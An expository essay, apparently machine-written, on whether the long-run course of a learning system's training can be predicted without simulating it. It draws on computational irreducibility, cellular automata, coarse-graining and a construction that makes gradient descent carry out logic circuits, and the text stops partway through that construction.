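# Can the long-run development of a learning system be predicted without simulating it?

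## What it means to predict a learning system without running it

A learning system changes its state repeatedly, by a fixed rule, in response to data. The best-known examples are the neural networks behind language models and image classifiers. Developers train such a network by making thousands or millions of small changes to it, and the usual way to find out where those changes lead is to carry them out. Whether the result can be found with less computation is a question about step-by-step processes in general. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram (1985) proposed that for many processes it cannot, and he called these processes computationally irreducible.

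At each step, a learning system uses its current state and the next piece of data to produce a new state: s(t+1) = F(s(t), d(t)), where s(t) is the state after t steps, d(t) is the data used at that step and F is the rule. In a neural network, the state consists of the weights, numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the units it feeds. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes training as a search among networks that share one architecture and differ only in their weights and similar adjustable numbers. The aim is to find the network whose predictions deviate least, on average, from the correct answers in the training data. The loss measures this deviation. Most training uses some form of gradient descent, in which the computer calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves all the weights a little in the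 direction that lowers the loss most. Researchers then check the trained network on a test set, which is data not used in training.

Before a run begins, people also choose settings, such as the size of each step, and a seed, a number that determines the run's random choices, including the initial weights and the order of the data. Once these are fixed along with the rule and the data, only small irregularities in the hardware can make two runs differ. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the related point that mathematics and code specify a neural network completely, so its training is in principle open to exact analysis. A question about step 1,000,000 therefore has an answer, but finding it may take as much computation as running the million steps. A shortcut is a method that answers a question about a later state with much less computation than carrying out every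 step up to it.

### A run with a shortcut

Suppose that a network has a single weight w, and that its loss is (h/2)(w − w\*)². Here w\* is the best value of the weight, and h is the curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends upwards on either side of w\*. The slope of the loss at w is h(w − w\*). Gradient descent with step size r subtracts r times the slope:

w(t+1) = w(t) − rh(w(t) − w\*)

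Write e(t) for the error w(t) − w\*. Subtracting w\* from both sides gives e(t+1) = (1 − rh)e(t), so every step multiplies the error by the same factor, and after t steps

e(t) = (1 − rh)^t e(0).

With h = 2 and r = 0.005, the factor is 0.99. If the best weight is 3 and the run starts at 8, the initial error is 5. It falls to 4.95 after one step, about 1.83 after 100 and about 0.000216 after 1,000. The weight at step 1,000 is therefore about 3.000216, and we can calculate it without knowing the weight at step 999. Repeated squaring gives the thousandth power of 0.99 in 14 multiplications, while the run takes 1,000 updates.

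The shortcut works because the curvature h is the same everywhere. In a real network the curvature changes as the weights move, so each step multiplies the error by a different factor, which depends on the weights that earlier steps produced. The total effect can no longer be written as one factor raised to a power. Another shortcut could still exist, since a more complicated rule may have some less obvious regularity.

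### Four things one may want to know

An exact-state question is about a system's detailed state at a later time, such as the value of a weight after 1,000 steps, or just its sign. These questions are very hard to answer for some networks. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) cites experiments in which researchers eliminated outside sources of randomness and changed a parameter by as little as one bit. The outcomes varied about as much as they did under several sources of noise combined. Predicting the exact outcome of such a run therefore requires knowing its starting point to the last digit.

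Another kind of prediction is whether an event ever happens, such as the loss falling below a given value or the run blowing up. In the one-weight example, the error first drops below 0.01 at step 619, and with h = 2 it grows without limit only if r exceeds 1. For other processes, a formula that gives such answers need not exist. Wolfram's example is a pattern that either grows forever or dies out. Running it for a million steps settles the question only if it dies out within that time, and for some processes the general question is undecidable, meaning that no procedure answers it correctly in every case. A learning system on a real computer has finite memory, so if it follows one fixed rule on endlessly repeating data, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself. Running it until then would in principle settle the question, but a thousand 32-bit weights have 2^32,000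 possible settings, a number with more than 9,600 digits.

An aggregate question is about a summary of the state, such as the average error on test data. Many different sets of weights can give the same average, so someone may be able to predict it without knowing any individual weight. The last kind of question is about the distribution of outcomes over seeds, such as what share of runs succeed and how widely their outcomes vary. If the starting weight in the example varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1, the weight at step 1,000 varies with a standard deviation of about 0.00004. A forecaster may predict this spread correctly without being able to tell which seed will lead to which outcome.

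### Formulas, algorithms, approximations and extrapolation

The expression (1 − rh)^t is a formula, like the equation that gives an idealised planet's position at any date. Formulas also exist for certain simplified networks. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) replaces a network's output with a linear approximation around its initial weights. One can then calculate the course of training for this linearised network from quantities computed at the start, without running gradient descent.

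An algorithm can be faster than step-by-step simulation and still compute every intermediate state. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) illustrates this with bacteria that divide once per generation and never die. A program that adds one for each new bacterium performs 2^n − 1 additions to reach generation n, which is 1,048,575 for n = 20. A program that doubles the total each generation needs only 20 doublings, but it still passes through every generation. A third program uses the formula 2^n, which takes about five multiplications by repeated squaring for n = 20, and skips most generations. The difference between computing faster and skipping generations matters when defining irreducibility.

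In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram notes that one can always write a rule that performs several steps of a process at once, but the new rule is more complicated and may not reduce the total work. True shortcuts tend to reduce it by much more. For some regular processes, he finds the outcome of a million steps in just 20, the number of binary digits in 1,000,000.

An approximation gives up some accuracy to save computation. *Predicting Training Time Without Training* (2020) uses a linearised model to predict how long a network will take to train. The method numerically solves an equation for how the network's outputs, which are fewer than its weights, change during training. The paper applies it to networks already trained on other data, because their weights are more likely to stay near their starting values, where the linear approximation is most accurate.

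Extrapolation extends the trend found in smaller or shorter runs. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their final losses and use it to predict the loss of a much larger model before training it. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* attributes the importance of such curves, known as scaling laws, to their having held across many orders of magnitude. Whether this is prediction "without simulating" is open to dispute. Every point on the curve comes from a completed run, so the method does simulate smaller relatives of the system, and the forecast relies on past regularity rather than a derivation. But the large run, which requires most of the compute, has not taken place when the forecast is made. If a shortcut is any method that uses less compute, extrapolation qualifies, provided that the total including the small runs is still lower. However, the fitted curve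 predicts only the loss and contains no information about individual weights.

### Computational irreducibility

In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram writes that the only way to predict an irreducible system's behaviour is to carry out "almost as many steps of computation" as the system itself performs. He contrasts this with chaos, where prediction fails because nobody knows the starting point precisely enough. An irreducible system offers no shortcut even to someone who knows its rule and starting point perfectly. Wolfram notes that it takes only 20 binary digits to ask about step 1,000,000, but answering requires following all million steps.

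Wolfram's main argument concerns universal systems, which can imitate any other computing system if they start from a suitable state. Suppose some device could always outrun a universal system. The universal system could imitate that device, so the device would have to outrun itself, which is impossible. Wolfram concludes that nothing can systematically outrun a universal system. This rules out a method that speeds up every computation, but a particular computation may still have a shortcut. For example, anyone can predict a universal computer running a program that prints zeros forever.

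Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, object that the definition is too loose to support proofs. It does not specify what counts as going through the steps, and if it literally means passing through exactly the same states, almost nothing qualifies. They imagine an algorithm that goes through n states, each slightly different from the true one, and a second algorithm that corrects the last state. Together the two algorithms save no work, even though they never pass through the true intermediate states. A trivial case would be a program that stores every weight of a network at double its value and halves them all after the final step.

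Some obvious repairs fail too. Requiring that later states take ever longer programs to describe is not enough, because a row of black cells that grows by one cell at each end per step meets that condition and is easy to predict. Zwirn and Delahaye also reject requiring that each state take a long time to produce from its shortest description, because a process may yield only a 0 or a 1 at each step, and a single digit is always easy to produce from its description. The hard part is finding the digit at step n with a single program that works for every n. For any single n, the fastest program prints the answer. Strictly, then, irreducibility is a property of an infinite family of questions, so it makes no sense to ask whether one finished training run was irreducible.

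Their final definition is relative to a model of computation, because the number of steps in a calculation depends on the machine. They use Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes. For example, to check whether a string of n symbols reads the same backwards, a machine with one tape needs a number of steps that grows as n², while a machine with two tapes needs only a multiple of n.

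1. Let f(n) be the state of the process after n steps. An enumerating machine computes f(n) by writing out f(1), f(2) and so on in order. Let T(n) be the time that the fastest such machine takes, ignoring constant factors.
2. A machine approximates the process if, on its way to the result, it writes intermediate data r(1), r(2) and so on, from which one fixed short program recovers f(1), f(2) and so on. Each recovery must take much less than T(n)/n, the average time per step.
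3. The process is computationally irreducible if every machine that computes f(n) for all n is an approximation in this sense.

It follows that no machine can be more than a constant factor faster than the fastest enumerating machine. Any machine that computes f(n) is an approximation by the definition, so we can turn it into an enumerating machine by inserting the short recovery program after each piece of intermediate data to write down the true state. Together, the n insertions add a negligible share of the running time, so the original machine was essentially no faster than an enumerating machine, and no enumerating machine can take less time than T(n).

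Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, revised the condition to let recovery take as long as an average step, up to a constant factor. The original condition required recovery to take much less time than that, which is impossible for the kind of process it was meant to cover. If each state is about n symbols long and the whole process takes about n² operations, the average step takes about n operations, but merely writing a state down also takes about n. Zwirn also calls a process strongly irreducible if the condition holds for every n, and irreducible if it holds for infinitely many n. For example, a process that follows an irreducible course at odd steps and always outputs 1 at even steps is irreducible but not strongly irreducible.

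Other papers draw slightly different distinctions. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) separates irreducibility from ordinary computational complexity on the ground that complexity classes compare inputs of different sizes, while one can ask whether a computation is irreducible from a single fixed starting state. In *A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility* (2023), a process is irreducible when the computation needed for two successive stretches equals the sum of what each needs separately.

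There is still no proven example. Zwirn and Delahaye listed candidates, including the n-th prime number and two well-known cellular automata (grids of cells that a simple local rule updates repeatedly), but left the proofs as an open problem. None of the candidates is a neural network in training. Twelve years later, in *Explaining Emergence*, Zwirn (2023) still listed a rigorous proof for one of those automata, rule 110, as remaining work.

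### Irreducible and still predictable

Even a system proven irreducible might still be partly predictable. Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility rules out prediction only at the highest standards: for all cases, over unlimited time, or with perfect accuracy and precision. He directs the argument at philosophers who define emergent phenomena as those that can be predicted only by simulation, but it applies to any process someone wants to forecast.

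He considers several precise versions of Wolfram's idea. If irreducibility means that no algorithm can tell in every case whether a process will halt, separate algorithms may still give correct answers for large groups of cases. If it means that no algorithm's running time grows more slowly, the guarantee holds only as n grows towards infinity. In his bacteria example, the program that counts every bacterium scales worse than the doubling program, but it is still faster than a wasteful version of that program up to generation 10. If irreducibility means that exact prediction is NP-hard, so that nobody knows an algorithm that stays fast as the problem grows, approximate answers may still be quick to compute.

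He adds that prediction in science comes in degrees. The Brier score, which weather forecasters use, adds up the squared gaps between the probability stated for each outcome and what happened, then averages these totals over all forecasts. Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst possible. If two forecasters are each right on six days out of ten, one who always claims 60% confidence scores 0.48, and one who always claims 90% scores 0.66. No real forecaster reliably scores zero, so a proof that perfect prediction is impossible doesn't rule out most of what people call prediction.

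The argument's point about unlimited time is partly right. Zwirn and Delahaye's theorem ignores constant factors, which can be large. A method that reproduced an irreducible run with a thousandth of the computation, whatever the length of the run, would be consistent with the theorem, yet anyone who needed the result would call it a shortcut. But small head starts like the one in the bacteria example are not counterexamples to Wolfram's claim, because he wrote "almost as many steps". Tabatabaei Ghomi's quotation of the sentence leaves out "almost".

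Asking for less detail can make some apparently irreducible systems easy to predict, but not necessarily all of them. Israeli and Goldenfeld merged neighbouring cells of apparently irreducible automata into larger ones and obtained coarser patterns that were easy to predict. Tabatabaei Ghomi infers from this work that irreducibility disappears in any coarse-grained view, but the examples do not support so general a claim. According to Zwirn, some automata, including rule 30, seem impossible to coarse-grain. Some questions also have no detail to give up. The sign of a weight is either positive or negative, so the only way to lower the standard is to accept being wrong some of the time. The definition of irreducibility allows for a yes-or-no question with a fast method that is right nine times in ten, and also for one where no fast method does better than a coin toss.

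An irreducible process may still be predictable to a useful standard, and Wolfram allowed in 1985 that simpler computations might answer some questions about irreducible systems. This doesn't guarantee that a good approximate forecast exists in any given case, so someone has to find one and test it.

Predicting a network's loss during training is a different problem from predicting its weights. *Predicting Training Time Without Training* compares a linearised model with the real pre-trained network it approximates, and finds that the weights of the two can follow substantially different paths. The linearised model still correctly predicts the network's outputs throughout training, and the outputs are all that is needed to compute the loss. A proof that the exact weights can't be predicted without running the training would therefore not rule out forecasting the loss, and even an accurate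 loss forecast is no evidence that the weights can be predicted that way.

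## Cellular automata and Wolfram's minimal learning models

The best-known candidates for computational irreducibility are cellular automata. The simplest consist of a single row of cells, each black or white. A cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns the middle cell a new colour for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. One of these automata has a shortcut that predicts it completely without simulating every step, while another has no known shortcut. The automata do not learn, because they receive no data, but in 2024 Wolfram combined such rules into simple learning systems.

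### Two patterns from one black cell

Suppose that a row is white except for one black cell. Under rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black, and otherwise it turns white. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the new value is the sum of the neighbours' values, reduced to its remainder after division by 2. If we leave out the reduction for the moment, the first rows are:

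```
      1
    1 0 1
  1 0 2 0 1
1 0 3 0 3 0 1
```

This is Pascal's triangle with gaps. The number in each cell counts the routes to it from the starting cell in t moves, each one cell to the left or right. Reaching position x takes k = (t + x)/2 moves to the right, which can be chosen from the t moves in C(t, k) = t!/(k!(t − k)!) ways. Taking remainders at every step gives the same result as taking them once at the end, so after t steps the cell at position x is black exactly when C(t, k) is odd. It is also white if t + x is odd or if x lies more than t cells from the start.

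A theorem by the nineteenth-century mathematician Édouard Lucas lets us tell whether C(t, k) is odd without calculating the coefficient, which may have hundreds of thousands of digits. It implies that C(t, k) is odd exactly when t has a binary 1 in every place where k has one. In binary, 1,000,000 is 11110100001001000000. For the cell at position 999,872, k is 999,936, or 11110100001000000000. Each of its 1s coincides with a 1 in t, so the cell is black. For the cell at position 999,998, k is 999,999, which ends in six 1s where t has 0s, so the cell is white. Comparing 20 pairs of digits replaces simulating a million steps, during which the pattern spreads over about a trillion cells. The theorem also gives the number of black cells in the row. Since t contains seven 1s, and k may have a 1 or a 0 in each of those places, there are 2^7 = 128 black cells.

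The shortcut also works for other starting rows. Each black cell produces its own copy of the pattern, and adding the copies and taking remainders gives the correct row.

Under rule 30, a cell takes the colour of its left neighbour, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour was black. If l, c and r are the old values of the left, centre and right cells, the new value is the remainder of l + c + r + cr after division by 2. The product cr equals 1 only when both cells are black, so the patterns of separate cells no longer add up, and the method for rule 90 fails. Another method might still work, but in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, Zenil and colleagues note that no shortcut is known for finding an arbitrary cell of rule 30. They think Wolfram's principle can be read as a claim about what people know rather than about the process itself.

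### What tests of rule 30 can show

Rule 30's centre column consists of the starting cell and the cells directly below it. Its first sixteen values are 1101110011000101, where 1 is black, so nine of the sixteen are black. Rule 90's centre column is white from the first step onwards, because the rule makes a cell white when its two neighbours match, and the pattern's symmetry means that the centre cell's neighbours always do.

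A statistical test of such a column counts how often each colour, or each short block of colours, appears and compares the counts with those expected from coin tosses. A column that passes for its first million cells could still settle into a repeating cycle later, or slowly come to contain more black cells than white. A column can also pass even if there is a shortcut for calculating its cells. For example, if a computer encrypts the number n with a good cipher and a fixed key, and keeps one digit of the result, the digits for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on pass the usual tests. Anyone who has the key can still calculate the millionth digit without calculating the others.

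Even a proof that the column never repeats and contains equal shares of black and white in the long run would not settle how much computation it takes to find a distant cell. For example, the sequence whose n-th value is 1 if n has an odd number of 1s in binary, and 0 otherwise, never settles into a cycle and has equal shares of 0s and 1s in the long run. Yet finding its value for n = 1,000,000 only requires counting the seven 1s in that number's binary form. If rule 30's column did settle into a cycle, one could find a distant cell from the remainder after dividing n by the cycle's length.

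Two neighbouring columns of rule 30 can't both become repetitive. The rule can be solved for l, so the cells in two neighbouring columns at every step determine the column to their left. If both columns repeated every p steps from step T onwards, the column to their left would too, and so would every column further left. But a column n cells to the left of the starting cell stays white until step n, when the edge of the pattern arrives and turns it black. If n is at least T + p, the column has been white for a whole cycle by then and would have to stay white forever, which is a contradiction. This argument doesn't rule out the centre column becoming repetitive by itself.

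One can also look for shortcuts by experiment, as Zenil and colleagues did with every Turing machine that has three internal states and two symbols. They ran each of these 2,985,984 machines on the inputs 0 to 20 for up to 1,000 steps. When a machine finished on some inputs but not on others, a program looked for formulas that fitted the outputs, running times and memory use of the finished runs, then used them to fill in the rest. The researchers applied the program to 1,684 machines and checked the results with longer runs. At first, it made wrong predictions for 45 machines and missed values for another 108. After they improved it, it made no wrong predictions and failed to find a formula for only eight machines, which had the longest running times, up to 894,481,409 steps.

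Shortcuts are thus common among very small programs, and the machines that could not be predicted are the ones that compute longest. The eight failures do not prove irreducibility, because a search can miss a formula that exists. The notation for the outputs sometimes hid a pattern. One machine's output is a longer and longer alternation of 1s and 0s, but in decimal notation it becomes 1, 2, 5, 10, 21, 42, 85, with the formula (2^(n+2) − 3 − (−1)^n)/6.

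### Merging cells

Another way to look for predictability is to ask for less detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), divided the row of an automaton A into blocks of N cells and merged each block into one larger cell. They then looked for a simpler automaton B that correctly describes the larger cells. If P is the map from blocks to larger cells, then for any three neighbouring blocks x₁, x₂ and x₃ the requirement is

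P(A^N(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = B(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃)),

where A^N means running A for N steps and reading off the middle block. In other words, running A for N steps and then merging must give the same result as merging first and then running B for one step. Israeli and Goldenfeld required exact agreement for every starting row.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's most informative example is rule 146, whose patterns look random. Under this rule, a cell turns black if it and both its neighbours were black, or if it was white and exactly one neighbour was black. They merged the cells in threes and made a larger cell black only if all three of its cells were black. The larger cells follow rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black. This works because, under rule 146, three adjacent black cells can arise only from five adjacent black cells one step earlier, so no wide black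 region can form, and existing ones lose a cell at each end per step. A region that starts 101 cells wide is 61 cells wide after 20 steps, whatever the surrounding cells do. The merged description omits the complicated pattern of smaller regions.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a merger for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their versions with left and right or black and white exchanged. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), they suspected that limited computing power explained these failures, because the number of possible maps grows extremely fast with block size. Blocks of seven cells already allow 2^128 maps to black and white. They could try every such map only for blocks of up to four cells. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular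 Automata*, extended the search to blocks of seven by abandoning a partly specified map as soon as it violated the requirement. They found 56 further pairs of rules in which one merges into the other, all at block sizes of five or six, but there is still no method for proving that a list of such pairs is complete.

The result is weaker evidence about irreducible systems than it seems from the figure of 240. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld counted as proven irreducible, because it is universal. They merged its cells into larger cells that follow rule 0, under which every cell turns white after one step. This works because rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so a larger cell that is black only for that sequence turns white after one step and stays white. The prediction is correct but gives almost no information about what rule 110 does. Rule 146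 has a useful merger, but nobody had shown the rule to be irreducible. To show that an irreducible system could have a useful merger, Israeli and Goldenfeld describe an automaton that runs rules 110 and 128 side by side. One can predict the half that follows rule 128, but only because the two halves never interact.

Zenil and colleagues are cautious for a different reason. They ask how anyone can know that such a prediction will keep working for all starting rows and any number of steps without running them all. For an exact merger, a finite check is enough. Three blocks of three cells have 2^9 = 512 possible colourings, and if the requirement holds for all of them, it holds everywhere in every row and, by repeated application, for any number of steps. The caution is better founded for rules without a known merger, since no finite number of failed searches shows that a larger block would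 fail too. It also applies when the merged automaton is itself complicated. Merging rule 110 in blocks of six can reduce 64 possible block states to 63, but someone would still have to run the 63-colour automaton step by step.

### Learning with arrays of rules

None of these automata adapts to a goal. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram makes them do so with a rule array, a grid in which each row is one time step and each position has its own rule, chosen from a list of two. The choice of rules corresponds to the weights of a neural network, and the colours that pass down the grid correspond to the values the network computes from its input.

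In one version, the two rules are 146 and 4. Under rule 4, a cell is black only if it was already black and both its neighbours were white. The first task is to find an array in which the pattern from one black cell survives for exactly 50 steps, and the loss is the distance between the actual lifetime and 50. Training goes as follows:

1. Choose one position in the grid at random and switch its rule to the other one.
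2. Run the whole array from the starting cell and measure the loss.
3. Keep the change if the loss has not risen, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat until the lifetime is 50.

Many changes don't affect the loss, and step 3 keeps them. The lifetime stays constant for long stretches while these changes accumulate, then suddenly jumps. In a similar task with a target of 30 steps, one run took 1,705 attempted changes, of which 780 contributed to the final array. A different seed leads to a different array.

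The lifetime task has an easy solution. Under rule 4, a lone black cell stays where it is, so if every position has rule 4, the pattern is a vertical line. Placing rule 146 at one position on the line turns the cell white, its neighbours stay white, and the pattern ends there. Random changes usually do not find this solution, and instead produce arrays in which the cells form a complicated pattern that dies out at the right moment. Wolfram could not identify a mechanism in these arrays.

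The same procedure worked on other tasks, including learning a function with sudden jumps from examples. The position of a single black cell in the top row gave the input x, and the position of a black cell in the bottom row gave the output. After 50,000 attempted changes, the array came close to the correct function. Wolfram then ran it on all possible top rows, including ones with several black cells, which had not occurred in training. The most common result was an entirely white bottom row, followed by the two outcomes for the function's values, 0 and 1. Changing a few cells in the top row could switch the outcome, and he found no simple description of which rows led to which outcome.

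Arrays using a different pair of rules, the logical operations And and Xor, learned functions of several true-or-false inputs. The learned arrays were larger than the smallest possible ones, and both kinds looked disordered. Wolfram also built an array by ordinary engineering, writing the function as a formula and then laying out its operations in the grid. This array was much easier to understand but larger than either of the others.

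He obtained similar results from a network in which every connection either reverses a value or leaves it unchanged, and every unit outputs the most common value it receives. It learned the function with jumps perfectly within a thousand random changes, and its final settings still looked random. A small discrete imitation of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learned to continue a wave. It failed on a more complicated curve, which it continued differently in different runs.

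Wolfram also tried a more systematic method, closer to gradient descent, which tests every possible single change and makes the one that reduces the loss most. An n-by-n grid has n² possible changes, and testing each one requires running up to n² cells, so each learning step takes about n⁴ operations. On the function with jumps, this method got stuck from almost any starting array, whereas random changes rarely did. On the lifetime task, starting from a grid with the same rule everywhere, it reached a solution slowly and in an orderly way. The regularity of a run can thus depend on the training method and the starting point as well as on the task.

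### Wolfram's argument from irreducibility

According to Wolfram, even very simple rules produce a great variety of complicated behaviour, and training selects a piece of it that fits the goal rather than building a mechanism step by step. He compares this to building a wall from stones found lying around instead of specially shaped bricks. There are many solutions, so random changes are likely to find one. Wolfram uses irreducibility to explain both why the available behaviour is so varied and why training rarely gets stuck, since the effects of changes are random enough that one of them eventually leads out of a dead end.

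Wolfram concludes from this that a system must be computationally reducible for people to know in advance what it will do, but must be capable of irreducible behaviour to make the fullest use of computation. He expects that restricting machine learning to programs people can understand would prevent most of its successes.

The engineered array doesn't fit this last claim well. It computes the same function as the learned arrays and can be inspected, but it is larger. In these small tasks, making the result foreseeable takes more cells but doesn't reduce accuracy. Recognising images or writing text might take too many extra cells to be practical, but we can't tell from rule arrays that compute functions of two or three inputs.

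Wolfram allows for exceptions, which he calls pockets of computational reducibility. *Can AI Solve Science?* claims that every irreducible process has infinitely many of them, and that science mostly studies these. In a gas, for example, the motion of individual molecules is complicated, but pressure and flow follow simple laws. Wolfram mentions training curves as a possible example in machine learning, since they are often smooth in large systems. He doubts whether such regularities reveal anything about how a trained system processes information, but forecasting the loss only requires predicting the curve.

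### Is irreducibility shown or assumed?

The evidence in Wolfram's essay on machine learning consists mainly of pictures. The patterns in trained arrays look complicated, and he concludes that the arrays use processes that "we can expect to be" irreducible. He bases this expectation on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, an unproven hypothesis. As he applies it in *Can AI Solve Science?*, a system and anyone trying to predict it perform computations of at most the same sophistication. If so, nobody could systematically jump ahead of the system. The machine learning essay does not prove that any trained array is irreducible.

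Strictly speaking, no single array can be irreducible, because irreducibility applies only to infinite families of questions and a finished array has a fixed size. An array that computes a function of three true-or-false inputs faces eight possible cases, so a table with eight entries can replace it, however disordered the array looks. In the lifetime task, the lifetime is known as soon as training ends, because training stops when it reaches 50. A precise claim of irreducibility would require arrays of unlimited size and a proof that finding their output takes about as much work as running them.

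In one experiment, Wolfram trained a neural network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters to predict a cellular automaton, using 32 million examples of its evolution. Given 64 steps of a pattern 64 cells wide, the network had to predict how the pattern would continue. It was mostly right where the behaviour was simple, but only roughly right where it was complicated. Wolfram notes that the network's loss had fallen in sudden jumps during training and that further jumps were possible. This network did not learn a good shortcut, but the experiment does not show that none exists.

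Irreducibility in a finished program does not necessarily make its training irreducible. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a grid has 1,000 positions, each starting with the wrong one of two rules, and that the loss counts the positions that differ from a list fixed in advance. Each attempt switches the rule at one random position, and the computer keeps the change only if it corrects that position. Each attempt misses a given position with probability 0.999, so the average number of wrong positions after t attempts is 1,000 × 0.999^t, or about 368 after 1,000 attempts and about 7 after 5,000. The final array is known before training begins. If the list has rule 30 in every position and the grid can be arbitrarily large, running the finished array is as hard as running rule 30, but its training is still easy to forecast.

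The reverse can also happen. If the list contains only rule 0, the finished array turns every cell white. But the computer might use rule 30's centre column, instead of random numbers, to decide which position to switch next. If that column is irreducible, the intermediate arrays may be as hard to predict as the column, even though the final array is trivial.

In Wolfram's models, the program and its training are more closely connected, because the computer has to run the array to decide whether to keep a change. If there is no shortcut to running the array, there is plausibly none to finding the exact sequence of kept changes. But this doesn't necessarily follow, because the decision depends only on whether the loss has risen, and a forecaster may be able to tell that without following every cell. The distribution of training times over seeds could be even easier to predict. Wolfram shows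 runs with several seeds, but he doesn't test whether one can predict how many attempts a run will need or when the next jump will come. A few thousand runs of the lifetime task would test this with little compute.

### From rule arrays to deep networks

One can extend Wolfram's argument to large neural networks that act in the world. Like ecosystems, they have a huge number of parts that influence one another and their surroundings. If the whole system is irreducible, the most efficient way to find out what a network will do in a given situation is to run it in exactly that situation. Studying its weights and internal signals in detail would offer no reliable shortcut. Models that ignore most of the detail could still make sound predictions, but only about a limited range of questions.

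This extension concerns what a trained network does, which can be harder or easier to predict than the course of its training, as in the made-up example. It also starts from an analogy with ecosystems. Predicting how an ecosystem will respond to an invasive species is notoriously difficult, but researchers can't record the state of every organism in it or restart it a thousand times. With a neural network, they can record every weight at every step of training, change one of them and run the training again.

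A more general reply is that irreducibility sorts systems into just two groups, while prediction comes in degrees, as Tabatabaei Ghomi also points out. Nearly every science relies on simplified models that might fail in new conditions. Such models have a poor record in ecology and a good one in chemistry, and calling both subjects irreducible would not explain the difference. Neural networks have many interacting parts, as ecosystems do, but experiments on them are easy to repeat, as in chemistry, so it is hard to say beforehand which record their study will match. Predictability may also depend on what is being predicted. Anyone can predict that the chess program AlphaZero will beat a beginner, but nobody can list the moves it will play without running it.

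## Gradient descent that can carry out any memory-bounded computation

Wolfram's case for irreducibility in machine learning rests on pictures of trained arrays and an unproven principle. *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang, 2019) proves a related claim for gradient descent, although it also needs an assumption. The paper shows how to choose training examples so that a very simple classifier, while it trains, carries out any computation that fits into a limited memory. A fast method for predicting one fact about the classifier's weights would therefore also solve a huge range of other problems, including many that computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

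### An update with a condition

The classifier is a support vector machine. It multiplies each number in its input x by its own weight and adds the products to get a score, w·x. It predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if the score is negative. The loss on an example with correct label y is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x)). This is zero when the score has the correct sign and a size of at least 1, and it rises linearly as y(w·x) falls below 1.

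Chatziafratis and colleagues use online gradient descent, which changes the weights after every single example. With a step size of 1, the rule is:

- if y(w·x) < 1, replace w with w + yx;
- if y(w·x) > 1, leave w as it is.

The construction avoids the borderline value of exactly 1, so each example either adds a fixed amount to the weights or leaves them unchanged, depending on the current weights. An example can therefore work like an if-statement, which tests a stored value and changes the memory only if the test succeeds.

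### Logic gates built from examples

In the construction, a weight of +1 stands for true, −1 for false and 0 for a value the computation has not yet set. Short sequences of examples, called gadgets, perform operations on these values. In the basic version, every example has the label +1, so the weights update whenever an example's score is below 1.

The simplest gadget uses two examples to reset a weight from +1 or −1 to 0. The first example has −2 in that weight's position and zeros everywhere else. If the weight is −1, the score is 2 and nothing changes. If the weight is +1, the score is −2, so the update adds −2 and the weight becomes −1. The weight is now −1 in both cases, so the second example, which has 1 in the same position, gives a score of −1. The update then adds 1 and leaves the weight at 0.

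Copying a value into an unset weight takes five examples. The first has −4 in the position of the original and 2 in the position of the copy. If the original is −1, the score is 4 and the two weights stay at (−1, 0). If the original is +1, the score is −4 and the weights change from (1, 0) to (−3, 2). The other four examples change (−1, 0) to (−1, −1) and (−3, 2) to (1, 1), so the second weight ends up equal to the first.

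A NAND gate outputs false if both its inputs are true, and true otherwise. One can build any logic circuit from NAND gates alone. The gadget for this gate takes two inputs and an unset third weight, and changes the three weights as follows:

| Step | Both true | First true, second false | Both false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | (−1, −1, 0) |
| Example (0, 0, −1) | (1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, −1) | (−1, −1, −1) |
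| Example (−2, −2, −2) | (−1, −1, −3) | (1, −1, −1) | (−1, −1, −1) |
| Reset the first two weights | (0, 0, −3) | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |
| Example (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

The key example is (−2, −2, −2), which triggers an update only when both inputs are true. An update requires a score below 1, and the example's score is −2 when both inputs are true, 2 when only one is, and 6 when neither is. The gadget erases its two inputs, so the construction needs copies.

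### One pass over the data runs the circuit once

Chatziafratis and colleagues start from a problem about circuits that have as many outputs as inputs. Such a circuit first runs with every input set to false, then runs repeatedly, each time with its previous outputs as inputs. The problem is to determine whether a given output, such as true-false-true, ever appears.

To turn this into a training problem, they assign one weight to each input and one to each gate, and keep two spare weights for copies. They also extend the circuit with an extra output that is true when the other outputs match the target. The very first weight serves as a flag. The examples then come in this order:

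1. For each input, a gadget sets the weight to false if it is still unset. This has an effect only on the first pass.
2. For each gate in turn, the copying gadget copies the gate's two inputs into the spare weights, and the NAND gadget writes the result into the gate's own weight.
3. If the extra output is true, a gadget adds 1 to the flag. Otherwise the flag doesn't change, even briefly.
4. The reset gadget clears the input weights, and the copying gadget fills them with the circuit's outputs.
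5. The reset gadget clears the gate weights for the next pass.

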